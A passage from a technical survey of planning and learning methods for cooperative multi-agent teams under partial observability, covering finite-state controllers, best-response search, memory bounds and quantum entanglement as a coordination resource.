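A team can be at an equilibrium and still be far from its best joint policy. In Amato and Zilberstein's game with one state, always choosing action 1 and always choosing action 2 are both equilibria, worth 20 and 30 in total, and any mismatch earns less. Which equilibrium alternating best responses will reach depends on the starting actions and on who improves first:

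| Starting actions of agents 1 and 2 | Final value if agent 1 improves first | Final value if agent 2 improves first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 and 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 and 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 and 2 | 30 | 30 |

Two of the four starts lead to the better equilibrium whichever agent goes first, so ten independent random starts would all miss it with probability 1 in 1,024. The order matters much more with stochastic starting controllers. If agent 1 goes first, it will switch to action 2 only when agent 2 chooses that action with a probability above 6/7, because switching alone would lower the team's reward from 2 to −10. If agent 2 goes first, it will choose action 2 as long as agent 1 chooses it with a probability above 1/14.

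You and colleagues tried random restarts and a more informed starting point. To get the informed starting point, they solved the problem as if the agents shared all their observations, then derived a controller for each agent from the solution. An agent following such a controller still lacks its partner's observations. In one version, it moves to its next node at random, according to how likely each of those observations is. In the other, it assumes the most likely one.

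The table gives their results for both kinds of start, with the better of the two informed versions, and the results of two earlier methods:

| Problem | One random start, mean | Best of 100 random starts | Informed start | Periodic controllers | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | −35.47 | 13.44 | 13.44 | 13.45 | 13.45 |
| Recycling robots | 30.60 | 31.62 | 26.57 | 31.84 | 31.93 |
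| Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid | 5.79 | 5.81 | 5.81 | 4.64 | 5.80 |
| Box pushing | – | – | 220.25 | 148.65 | 224.43 |
| Mars rovers | – | – | 26.91 | 24.13 | 26.94 |

On the tiger problem, a single random start usually failed, and 100 of them took almost three and a half hours. The informed start reached the same value in about 200 seconds, with six nodes per agent. But on the recycling robots it did worse than an average random start. Even the best of 100 random starts was slightly below the optimum there, so restarts don't guarantee an optimal controller in practice. In theory, unlimited restarts find the best joint controller within the size limit with probability 1, but there is no way to know in advance how many are needed.

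The controllers for the larger problems were big. For box pushing they had 250 and 408 nodes, while the mixed-integer program's controllers had seven and eight nodes and a lower value. But on the three smaller problems, the largest final controllers were not the best, and a new response sometimes had fewer nodes and a higher value than the controller it replaced.

### Best responses from a simulator

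SARSOP needs all the transition and observation probabilities. In *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs*, You, Thomas and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called MC-JESP that needs only a simulator, which takes a state and a joint action and returns a next state, the observations and a reward. The other agents' controllers supply those agents' actions and nodes.

The program builds each controller one node at a time. Each node stores sampled hidden states that represent the agent's belief at that node. Starting with the nodes the agent is most likely to reach, the program simulates the node's action and groups the resulting samples by observation. If an existing node's belief is similar to the samples for an observation, or the controller is full, the program links that observation to the node with the closest belief. Otherwise it adds a node and runs POMCP for one second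 to choose the new node's action. POMCP is a planner that simulates many possible futures from a belief and returns the action that looks best.

| Problem | Mean of single runs | Best of 20 runs | Time for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | −2.33 | 13.44 | 5,620 s |
| Recycling robots | 30.74 | 31.92 | 5,260 s |
| Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid | 5.80 | 5.81 | 11,900 s |
| Box pushing | 220.94 | 223.84 | 9,740 s |
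| Mars rovers | 25.89 | 26.45 | 6,980 s |

No controller had more than 50 nodes, yet on box pushing the best run beat the much larger controllers of 2021. On box pushing and the Mars rovers, even the average run did better than the stick-breaking method, which also works without a full model. The tiger problem was the only one where results still depended heavily on restarts. Giving POMCP up to 30 seconds per node on that problem raised the mean and reduced the spread of results, but made very good results rarer. Planning errors may occasionally help the search escape a poor equilibrium.

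### Problems where only the start is uncertain

Many robot planning tasks involve little randomness once they begin. For example, a robot may not know whether a door is locked until it reaches the door. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the starting state is uncertain but every later transition and observation is deterministic.

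They prove that the best-response problem is then also deterministic if the other agents have deterministic controllers. The pair (s, q₂) fixes agent 2's action. Together with agent 1's action, this fixes the next state, both observations and agent 2's next node. For a given sequence of agent 1's actions, each possible starting state therefore leads to exactly one current pair (s, q₂). Agent 1's belief never contains more possible pairs than it did at the start, and each observation can only rule some out.

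Their algorithm, IDPP, solves each best-response problem with Det-MCVI, a solver for deterministic POMDPs. It computes the initial controllers by planning for each agent as if the others could see the state and followed a policy for the underlying MDP. It then alternates best responses as before.

You and colleagues tested it on two new problems, always with two agents. In the *Canadian traveller* problem, each agent must reach its own goal in a road network where some roads may be blocked. It sees whether a road is blocked only on arriving at one end, but it can also watch where its partner goes. Reaching a goal earns 500, and each move costs the length of the road. In the *collecting* problem, the agents carry boxes to goal squares for 100 each, and each agent sees only the squares next to its own. The table gives mean returns, with running times in brackets:

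| Problem | States | IDPP | MC-JESP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 913 (2 s) | 874 (159 s) | 809 |
| Traveller, 8 uncertain roads | 65,500 | 868 (15 s) | 744 (198 s) | 543 |
| Traveller, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | 798 (571 s) | 460 (1,381 s) | 428 |
| Traveller, 14 uncertain roads | over 10 million | 873 (1,707 s) | 531 (4,116 s) | 253 |
| Collecting, 2 boxes | 4,700 | 184 (2 s) | 178 (384 s) | 125 |
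| Collecting, 4 boxes | 2.82 million | 316 (4,662 s) | 237 (8,510 s) | 198 |

MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for cooperative reinforcement learning, here used agents with recurrent networks. Inf-JESP did slightly better than IDPP on the smallest instance of each problem, with values of 918 and 186, but failed on all the larger ones. An optimal search for only ten steps ran out of memory even on the smallest traveller problem.

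The largest traveller problem has more than 10 million states but only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible starts, which keeps the beliefs manageable. On this problem, alternating best responses raised the value of the first controllers from 517 to 873. None of this carries over to problems with random transitions or noisy observations, such as the tiger problem.

### Extracting a controller from a trained network

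SARSOP, POMCP and Det-MCVI have all been used for the best-response step in planning for teams. Several newer methods also produce controllers for POMDPs and could be used for this step instead, but their papers report no experiments on teams.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lexpop, a method that first trains a recurrent neural network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on many parallel simulations. The network's memory is a list of real numbers that it updates after each observation. Lexpop then extracts a controller from the network's recorded behaviour in one of two ways.

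The first uses Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges two points if the network's later behaviour does not differ significantly between them. Each merged group becomes a node. The second trains another network, limited to a chosen number of memory states, to imitate the original. Feeding in every combination of memory state and observation gives the controller's full table. Finally, the model checker Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models, computes the controller's value from the Markov chain that the controller and environment form together.

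The comparison is with SAYNT, a leading tool that combines belief exploration with a search over controllers. Each method had about half an hour. The controllers in the last column come from the imitating network and have three nodes:

| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Trained network, estimated | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
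| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Communication network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The extracted controllers performed almost as well as the networks and clearly beat SAYNT on the larger problems. They are Mealy machines, which partly explains why three nodes were enough.

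Extraction was harder when one controller had to work in thousands of slightly different environments. On one such problem, the network kept improving during training while the extracted controller fell behind. A second network, trained to imitate the first without a limit on memory states, did keep up, so the controller's small number of memory states caused the gap. In alternating best responses, a poor extraction would waste time but could not lower the team's value, because the planner keeps a new controller only if it is better.

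### Synthesis by model checking and satisfiability solving

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, also learn an automaton, but they get their examples from a planner instead of a trained network. Their method, CPLUS, adapts L*, a classic algorithm that learns a finite automaton through queries about it. CPLUS queries the planner DESPOT for its action after selected histories. Two histories share a node if they lead to the same actions under every continuation tried so far. Storm then checks whether the resulting controller keeps the agent safe with at least the required probability. If not, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to failure. CPLUS searches these paths for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, adds the distinction it finds, and repeats the process.

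CPLUS guarantees that every controller it returns meets the requirement, and that the search ends if DESPOT's policy meets the requirement by a small margin and fits in a finite controller. In one test, a robot had to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. But PAYNT was far better on random grids where one node is usually enough. In the 20 × 20 grids with a required safety of 0.5, PAYNT succeeded in four cases out of five and CPLUS in none. CPLUS also slows down as the number of observations grows. Using CPLUS for best responses would take further work, because it checks safety or reaching a goal, not discounted reward.

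Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, divide the work between Storm and Z3, a solver for logical constraints. Z3 fixes the controller's choices one after another. Storm then computes the value the agent could reach if it could make the remaining choices separately in every state. If this value is below the target, no completion of the partial controller can meet the target. Z3 records the choices that contributed to the failure and never tries that combination again. Meuleau and colleagues' branch-and-bound search uses a similar bound, but Z3 can rule out many partial controllers after a single failure.

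Their program, SMPMC, solved 262 of 372 benchmark problems within 30 minutes each. On the 106 that require only a deterministic controller of fixed size or a similar design, it solved 88 and PAYNT solved 86, so the advance is mainly in flexibility. SMPMC can also require that a policy work in several environments or fit in a small decision tree. In principle it could handle a whole team at once, because it accepts constraints like the rule that an agent must act the same way whenever it is in the same node. The bound would then be as loose as in best-first search for teams.

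### How much a lack of memory must cost

None of these methods shows whether a controller performs poorly because the search missed a better one or because the controller has too few nodes. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss of any controller with at most 2ᴮ nodes, relative to an agent that remembers everything. The bound holds even if the controller makes random choices and its rules change from step to step, so it also covers an agent with a clock.

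The proof looks for N groups of beliefs that require different actions, where any wrong action costs at least η. To act correctly, the agent must be able to tell from its node and its latest observation which group it is in. If the agent is in one of these situations at step t with probability p, its loss is at least

γᵗ η p (H − I − 1) / log₂ N

whenever H − I is more than 1. Here H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the group after the observation, and I is the most that 2ᴮ nodes can reveal about it. For example, with 256 equally likely groups, an uninformative observation and eight nodes, H is 8 and I is at most 3. The loss is then at least half of γᵗηp.

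In one example, the bound can be made exact. An object moves at random around a circle of K positions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the right one. With probability r the sensor shows the position, and otherwise only the latest movement. If 2ᴮ divides K, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − r)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

With K = 16, r = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent with unlimited memory earns 10. A controller with two nodes loses at least 3.94 of this, one with four nodes at least 3.38 and one with eight at least 2.25, while one with 16 nodes need not lose anything. Going from eight nodes to 16 gains more than the earlier doublings combined, so a planner that stopped adding nodes after a few small gains would stop too early.

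Kutay and colleagues also propose RECAP, a method for choosing the nodes. Each node stands for a typical belief just before an observation. The agent corrects this belief with what it observes, acts, predicts the next belief and moves to the node that best represents it. RECAP selects the beliefs from simulations and gives the most weight to avoiding wrong actions. Among methods with equal memory, it was best or tied for best on nine of 11 small benchmarks, with 4 to 16 nodes. On a 4 × 4 maze it scored 3.71, compared with 3.73 for a planner with the full belief and 1.48 for the next best method with equal memory. On a harder maze it scored only 0.60 of a possible 2.08.

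For a team, the bound would apply to one agent's best response to fixed partners, but not to what the team could gain if several agents changed their controllers together.

### Explicit controllers and recurrent networks

Most work on cooperative reinforcement learning now gives each agent a recurrent network instead of a controller. A small explicit controller is easier to read, but a controller with few nodes can still need a lot of storage. The three-node controller for the evade problem needs a table of about 474,000 entries, one for each pair of a node and an observation. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer, has about 33,000 weights with 64 inputs and 64 memory units, however many observations there are. It can also treat similar observations alike, whereas the table handles each one separately.

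Finite-state controllers are easier to check than recurrent networks, because a program can compute a controller's value or probability of failure directly. Hudák and colleagues note that an exact calculation is generally intractable for a recurrent network, so they estimate values from 512 simulated episodes. A sample of this size might miss rare failures, and if a network succeeds in about 60 per cent of the episodes, its true success rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

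This advantage shrinks as teams and controllers grow, because the number of value equations multiplies. The box-pushing controllers of You and colleagues have 250 and 408 nodes, which gives 10.2 million equations, counting combinations that never occur. On the deterministic problems, You and colleagues estimated values from 100,000 episodes, even for the controllers, although a single episode from each possible start would have given practically exact values.

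The results for IDPP give the most direct comparison of controllers and neural networks on teams, and the controllers did better on every instance. But the networks trained for only 10,000 episodes of at most 100 steps and had to learn from rare rewards, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The gap also depended on the learning algorithm. On the traveller problem with eight uncertain roads, independent Q-learning with recurrent networks reached 696, compared with 543 for MAPPO and 868 for IDPP.

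The planners also had more information. Inf-JESP needs every probability in the model, and MC-JESP needs a simulator that it can restart from any state. Reinforcement learning needs only episodes that begin at the usual start, so it can still be used when nobody can write down the model. Lexpop uses a neural network to handle large state spaces, but it still needs the model to check the controller it extracts.

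## Shared signals in learning and correlation through entanglement, 2007 to 2026

Like agents with finite-state controllers, agents with recurrent networks can use a shared random signal. In 2019, Chen, Guo and colleagues proposed signal-instructed coordination, in which all agents receive the same random signal during and after training. Since a network may learn to ignore the signal, the training objective also rewards a strong statistical link between the signal and the team's behaviour. Adding the signal raised the rewards of several existing learning algorithms on matrix games and a predator-prey game.

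In the same year, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues used a shared signal to improve exploration. Agents that choose random actions independently rarely try the same unusual plan at the same time. In their method, MAVEN, the agents receive a shared random signal at the start of an episode and keep it until the end, so they explore one joint plan at a time. This is a correlation device that never leaves its starting state. Measured mainly by win rate in simulated StarCraft battles, MAVEN beat QMIX, the algorithm it extends, on some of the harder maps.

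By the theorem on removing the device, a shared signal cannot raise the best value that agents with enough memory can reach. It helps by making good policies easier to find during training. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026) remark in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that research on shared randomness has mostly aimed at efficient computation rather than a wider range of policies. Widening the range requires correlations that no shared signal can produce.

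### Behaviour that no shared signal can produce

Suppose agent 1 observes o₁, agent 2 observes o₂, and each then chooses an action. Their joint behaviour satisfies the no-signalling condition if

Σ P(a₁, a₂ | o₁, o₂) = Σ P(a₁, a₂ | o₁, o₂′), for every a₁, o₁, o₂ and o₂′

where both sums run over a₂, and if the same holds with the agents exchanged. An agent's action probabilities then do not depend on what only the other agent sees. The linear constraints in the 2007 nonlinear program had this form, with nodes in place of observations.

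Agents with a correlation device always meet this condition, because each acts only on its own observation and on a signal that is independent of both observations. It is natural to guess that a shared signal can also produce every behaviour that meets the condition. Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, disproved this with a small example. Each agent observes 0 or 1 and chooses action 0, 1 or 2. Agent 1 chooses each action with probability 1/3, and agent 2's action is related to it as follows:

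| Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | Agent 2's action if agent 1 chooses 0 | If it chooses 1 | If it chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 2 also chooses each action with probability 1/3 in every row, so neither agent's action reveals anything about the other's observation.

No shared signal can produce this table. Once the signal and any private random numbers are fixed, each agent's action depends only on its own observation, and these choices must fit all four rows. If agent 1 chooses 0 when it observes 1, then by the first two rows agent 2 must choose 0 when it observes 1, and 1 when it observes 0. By the third row, agent 1 must choose 2 when it observes 0. The last row then requires agent 2 to choose 0 when it observes 0, which contradicts the second row. The other two starting choices fail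 in the same way. If all four pairs of observations are equally likely, agents with a shared signal can fit the table at most three times out of four.

The agents could produce the table by communicating. Agent 1 could choose its action at random and send its observation and action to agent 2, which would look up its own action. The resulting behaviour would still satisfy the no-signalling condition. Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, illustrate this with an example in which each agent has two actions. The agents can produce the required behaviour with one-way messages, or with signals from a mediator who sees both observations, but not with a signal that is independent of the observations. No-signalling is a condition on probabilities, so it cannot show whether the agents communicated in a particular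 case. A team that does not communicate must satisfy it, but a behaviour that satisfies it may have no physical implementation without communication.

### Entanglement

Quantum physics allows some of these additional behaviours without any communication. A qubit is a physical system, such as the polarization of a photon, that gives one of two results when someone measures it at an angle they choose. A laboratory can prepare two qubits in a joint state, called an entangled state, and give one to each agent before they separate. In a common example, the Bell state, each agent gets 0 or 1 with equal probability at any angle. If the two agents' angles differ by θ, their results agree with probability cos² θ.

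The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows how a team can use entanglement. Each of two agents receives a random bit and answers with a bit. The team wins if the answers match, except when both agents receive 1, in which case the answers must differ. Without entanglement, the team wins at most 75 per cent of the time. If each agent has a fixed answer for each bit it might receive, winning the three cases that require a match makes all four answers equal, so the team loses when both agents receive 1. A shared signal only lets the team choose among such fixed answers at random, so it cannot raise the limit.

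If the agents share a Bell state, agent 1 can measure at 0° if it receives 0 and at 45° if it receives 1. For the same inputs, agent 2 measures at 22.5° and −22.5°. The angles differ by 22.5° in the three cases that require matching answers, and by 67.5° in the one that requires different answers. In every case the team wins with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854, the highest quantum physics allows.

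The agents do not send each other anything. Agent 1 gets each result half the time whatever angle agent 2 chooses, and even if agent 2 never measures. The correlations are still stronger than any list of answers drawn up in advance could produce. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed this, and some of that work won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The no-signalling condition permits a behaviour that wins the CHSH game every time, but entanglement cannot produce it. Gardiner and colleagues order the possibilities so that each allows strictly more behaviours than the one before: independent choices, shared randomness, entanglement, the no-signalling condition, and full communication, which allows every behaviour.

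### A small gain in a single decision

In *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022) found that entanglement can help a team that acts only once, although a shared random signal cannot. In their example, two agents estimate a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each has a separate reading of the bit that is correct with probability 0.8. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team's estimate is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. A correct estimate earns 1 if the bit is 0 and 3 if it is 1.

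| Allowed behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Best with a shared random signal | 1.6 |
| The entangled strategy of Deshpande and Kulkarni | 1.615 |
| Best under the no-signalling condition alone | 1.76 |

Without entanglement, the best plan is for one agent to follow its reading while the other always chooses 0. This earns 0.8 × (1 + 3)/2 = 1.6 but does not use the second agent's reading. A planner who saw both readings would estimate 1 unless both were 0, because a correct 1 is worth three times as much as a correct 0. That rule earns 1.76, and a behaviour that satisfies the no-signalling condition can carry it out.

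Entangled agents can follow the rule only approximately. In Deshpande and Kulkarni's strategy, the estimate is always 1 if both readings are 1, is 1 with probability ¾ if they differ, and is 0 with probability ¾ if both are 0. Adjusting the measurement angles would raise the expected reward to about 1.63.

The advantage from entanglement disappears if the two correct estimates earn the same reward. The two estimates are then equally good when the readings disagree, so the team loses nothing by following one agent. The advantage also disappears if both readings are too unreliable, or if one agent's reading is so much better that that agent should decide alone. In some of these cases, a no-signalling behaviour could still improve on the classical optimum, but no entangled strategy can.

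### A gain that memory cannot replace

These examples involve a single decision. Anantharam (2024), in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*, gives a problem in which a team that acts repeatedly cannot make up for the lack of entanglement by remembering what happened before.

At each step, the environment picks a row and a column of a three-by-three grid. Agent 1 sees only the row and fills its three squares with 1s and −1s whose product is 1. Agent 2 sees only the column and fills its three squares with 1s and −1s whose product is −1. The row and column share one square, and the team earns 1 if both agents put the same number there and loses 1 otherwise. The probabilities of the next row and column may depend on the current row and column and on the agents' actions, but each of the nine combinations always has a probability greater than some δ between 0 and 1/9.

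Consider what the agents would do for every possible row and column at a given step. Agent 1's three rows form a complete grid in which the product of all nine numbers is 1. Agent 2's three columns form a grid whose product is −1. The grids must therefore differ in at least one square, and the environment picks that square with probability at least δ. A mismatch costs 2 compared with a match, so the expected reward is at most

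(1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ

Anantharam proves that the bound still holds with unlimited memory, even if the agents have any amount of shared randomness and each learns all of the other's past observations. Past observations do not determine the present row and column, and each agent sees only one of them.

With entanglement, the agents earn 1 at every step. They use two fresh Bell states per step, so each holds two qubits. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the results, 1 or −1, of measuring the first and second qubit at 0°, and let X₁ and X₂ be the results at 45°. The agents fill their squares with the results of these measurements, known as the Mermin–Peres square:

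| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Z₂ | Z₁ | Z₁Z₂ |
| Row 2 | X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ |
| Row 3 | −X₁Z₂ | −Z₁X₂ | Y₁Y₂ |

An entry with two letters is one measurement on both qubits, and Y is a third type of measurement. Under quantum mechanics, the results in any row multiply to 1 and those in any column multiply to −1. If both agents measure the same entry, they get the same result.

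No fixed numbers could have these properties. If the X's and Z's had values in advance, the last square would have to equal X₁X₂Z₁Z₂ by row 3 and −X₁X₂Z₁Z₂ by column 3. The contradiction never appears because each agent measures only one row or one column.

Anantharam's result concerns the average reward over unlimited time, but the argument applies to every step after the first, so it also gives a bound with discounting. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, entangled agents earn a discounted total of 10. Without entanglement, the team earns at most 1 at the first step and 0.8 at each later step before discounting, so its discounted total is at most 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2.

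A correlation device saves memory, since a team with larger controllers can always match it. Entanglement can do more, because in Anantharam's problem entangled agents with no memory outperform unentangled agents with controllers of any size.

### When agents can work out what they do not see

An advantage in a single decision does not guarantee one over time. Anantharam shows this by keeping the same grid and rewards but making the environment predictable. It now goes through all nine squares in a fixed order, written here as (row, column):

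(1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (2,2), (3,3), (3,1), (1,3), (2,1), (3,2), and back to (1,1)

At the first step, a team without entanglement wins on at most eight of the nine possible starting squares. If all nine are equally likely, its expected reward for that step is at most 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9, compared with 1 for entangled agents.

After three observations, however, each agent knows where the environment is in the cycle. For example, if agent 1 sees rows 1, 1 and 2, the current square must be (2,3), because those rows occur in that order at only one place. Any three successive columns also identify the square. From then on, both agents can put 1 in the shared square and choose their other numbers to give the required products. This earns them 1 at every step, so entanglement cannot raise their long-run average. With discounting, entanglement can still improve the first step, but not the second, because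 a team without it can already win the second step for certain if agent 1 fills its row with 1s. Two successive columns always rule out at least one row, so agent 2 can put a −1 where its column meets that row and 1s in the other two squares.

Even in this problem, entanglement can save memory. The entangled agents use only their latest observation. Without entanglement, a team limited to its latest observations would average at most 7/9, because the environment visits every square equally often. Gardiner and colleagues ask whether entanglement can reduce the size of finite-state controllers. It does for the cycle, but this example does not show how often that happens. Anantharam leaves open which Dec-POMDPs have a quantum advantage.

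### Training agents to use entanglement

In these examples, researchers worked out the measurements by hand. In February 2026, Gardiner and colleagues published a method that learns them from experience. A neural network takes an agent's observation and outputs one matrix Zⱼ for each possible measurement result j. The method turns these into a valid measurement by the formula

Mⱼ = S^(−1/2) exp(Zⱼ) S^(−1/2), where S = Σ exp(Zⱼ)

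after making each Zⱼ equal to its own conjugate transpose. The matrices Mⱼ add up to the identity matrix, just as probabilities add up to 1. If they are single numbers, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. It is differentiable, so standard gradient methods can train the whole policy. Each agent receives its measurement result as advice and then chooses an action.

Gardiner and colleagues first tested the method on four games with a single round. The GHZ game has three players. In the two rendezvous games, two players on a graph each make one move and try to reach the same point without knowing where the other started. The table shows the probability of winning, and how much of the possible gain from entanglement the worst of 30 training runs achieved:

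| Game | Best without entanglement | Upper bound with entanglement | Share of the gain in the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.75 | 0.854 | 99.9% |
| GHZ | 0.75 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Rendezvous, tetrahedron | 0.625 | 0.645 | 84.3% |
| Rendezvous, cube | 0.3125 | 0.3225 | 40.9% |

These runs included a bonus for random behaviour. Without the bonus, at least one run in every game did no better than the best classical strategy. When there is no entanglement, some deterministic strategy is always optimal, and Gardiner and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck on such a strategy unless something rewards randomness.

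Their sequential task has two routers that send customers' requests to two servers. Requests arrive in pairs, one at each router, and each router sees only the size of its own. A server with no customers works on a background task and earns a reward equal to the square of the time it works without interruption. The goal is to keep these uninterrupted periods long without making customers wait too long. At most levels of background output, the trained routers achieved shorter customer waits than the theoretical optimum for routers with only shared randomness.

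That optimum is for routers that have no memory and treat both servers alike, as the task requires. The experiment therefore does not show that entanglement beats routers with memory. A router that recorded the times between arrivals could estimate how full the queues were, and Gardiner and colleagues leave open whether entanglement would still give an advantage in that case.

Dahia and Szabo (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own small quantum circuit and trained pairs of agents on the CHSH game. Pairs with entanglement won more than 75 per cent of rounds and approached the limit of 85.4 per cent. Pairs with the same circuits but no entanglement did no better than ordinary agents, so the gain came from entanglement rather than the circuits themselves.

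The results were different on two grid tasks. In cooperative navigation, circuits without entanglement succeeded in about 85 per cent of episodes and ordinary networks in about 40 per cent, while entangled agents mostly failed. Every agent in this task sees all the positions, so entanglement has no private information to help with. In a coin-collecting game with partly conflicting interests, entanglement helped the circuits when there were two players, but only one of four entangled states clearly helped when there were four players. No entangled version matched ordinary networks.

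Dahia and Szabo argue that Gardiner and colleagues' earlier method is not fully decentralized because its agents depend on a shared coordinator while acting. This contradicts Gardiner and colleagues' own account, in which the coordinator is a single model during training but each agent can measure its own qubits separately afterwards.

Bugu (2026), in *Payoff-Free Coordination Reveals Hidden Quantum Correlation Structure*, used entanglement without any training to keep identical agents from choosing the same action. Measuring the shared state makes exactly one agent a leader, which takes a reserved action, while the others choose among the rest. In a simulation with random disturbances, five agents and four actions, a given pair of agents chose the same action with probability 0.205. Agents that follow the same rule and share only a random signal cannot get below 0.25, because their choices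 given the signal are independent with the same probabilities p(a), and the chance of a match, Σ p(a)², is at least 1/4 with four actions.

Bugu found no gain in expected payoff. The limit of 0.25 does not apply to a Dec-POMDP team whose planner can give each agent a different controller. If four of the five agents each take a different action and the fifth takes the same action as one of them, only one of the ten pairs matches.

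All these experiments ran in simulation. Dahia and Szabo's simulated qubits had no noise, and they warn that the advantage could shrink or vanish on real hardware. Gardiner and colleagues note that physical implementation is difficult even in simple cases. Agents that cannot communicate would need to store many entangled qubits in advance, and each measurement uses some up. If messages are possible but too slow, as in high-frequency trading, optical fibres could supply new entangled photons while the agents act.
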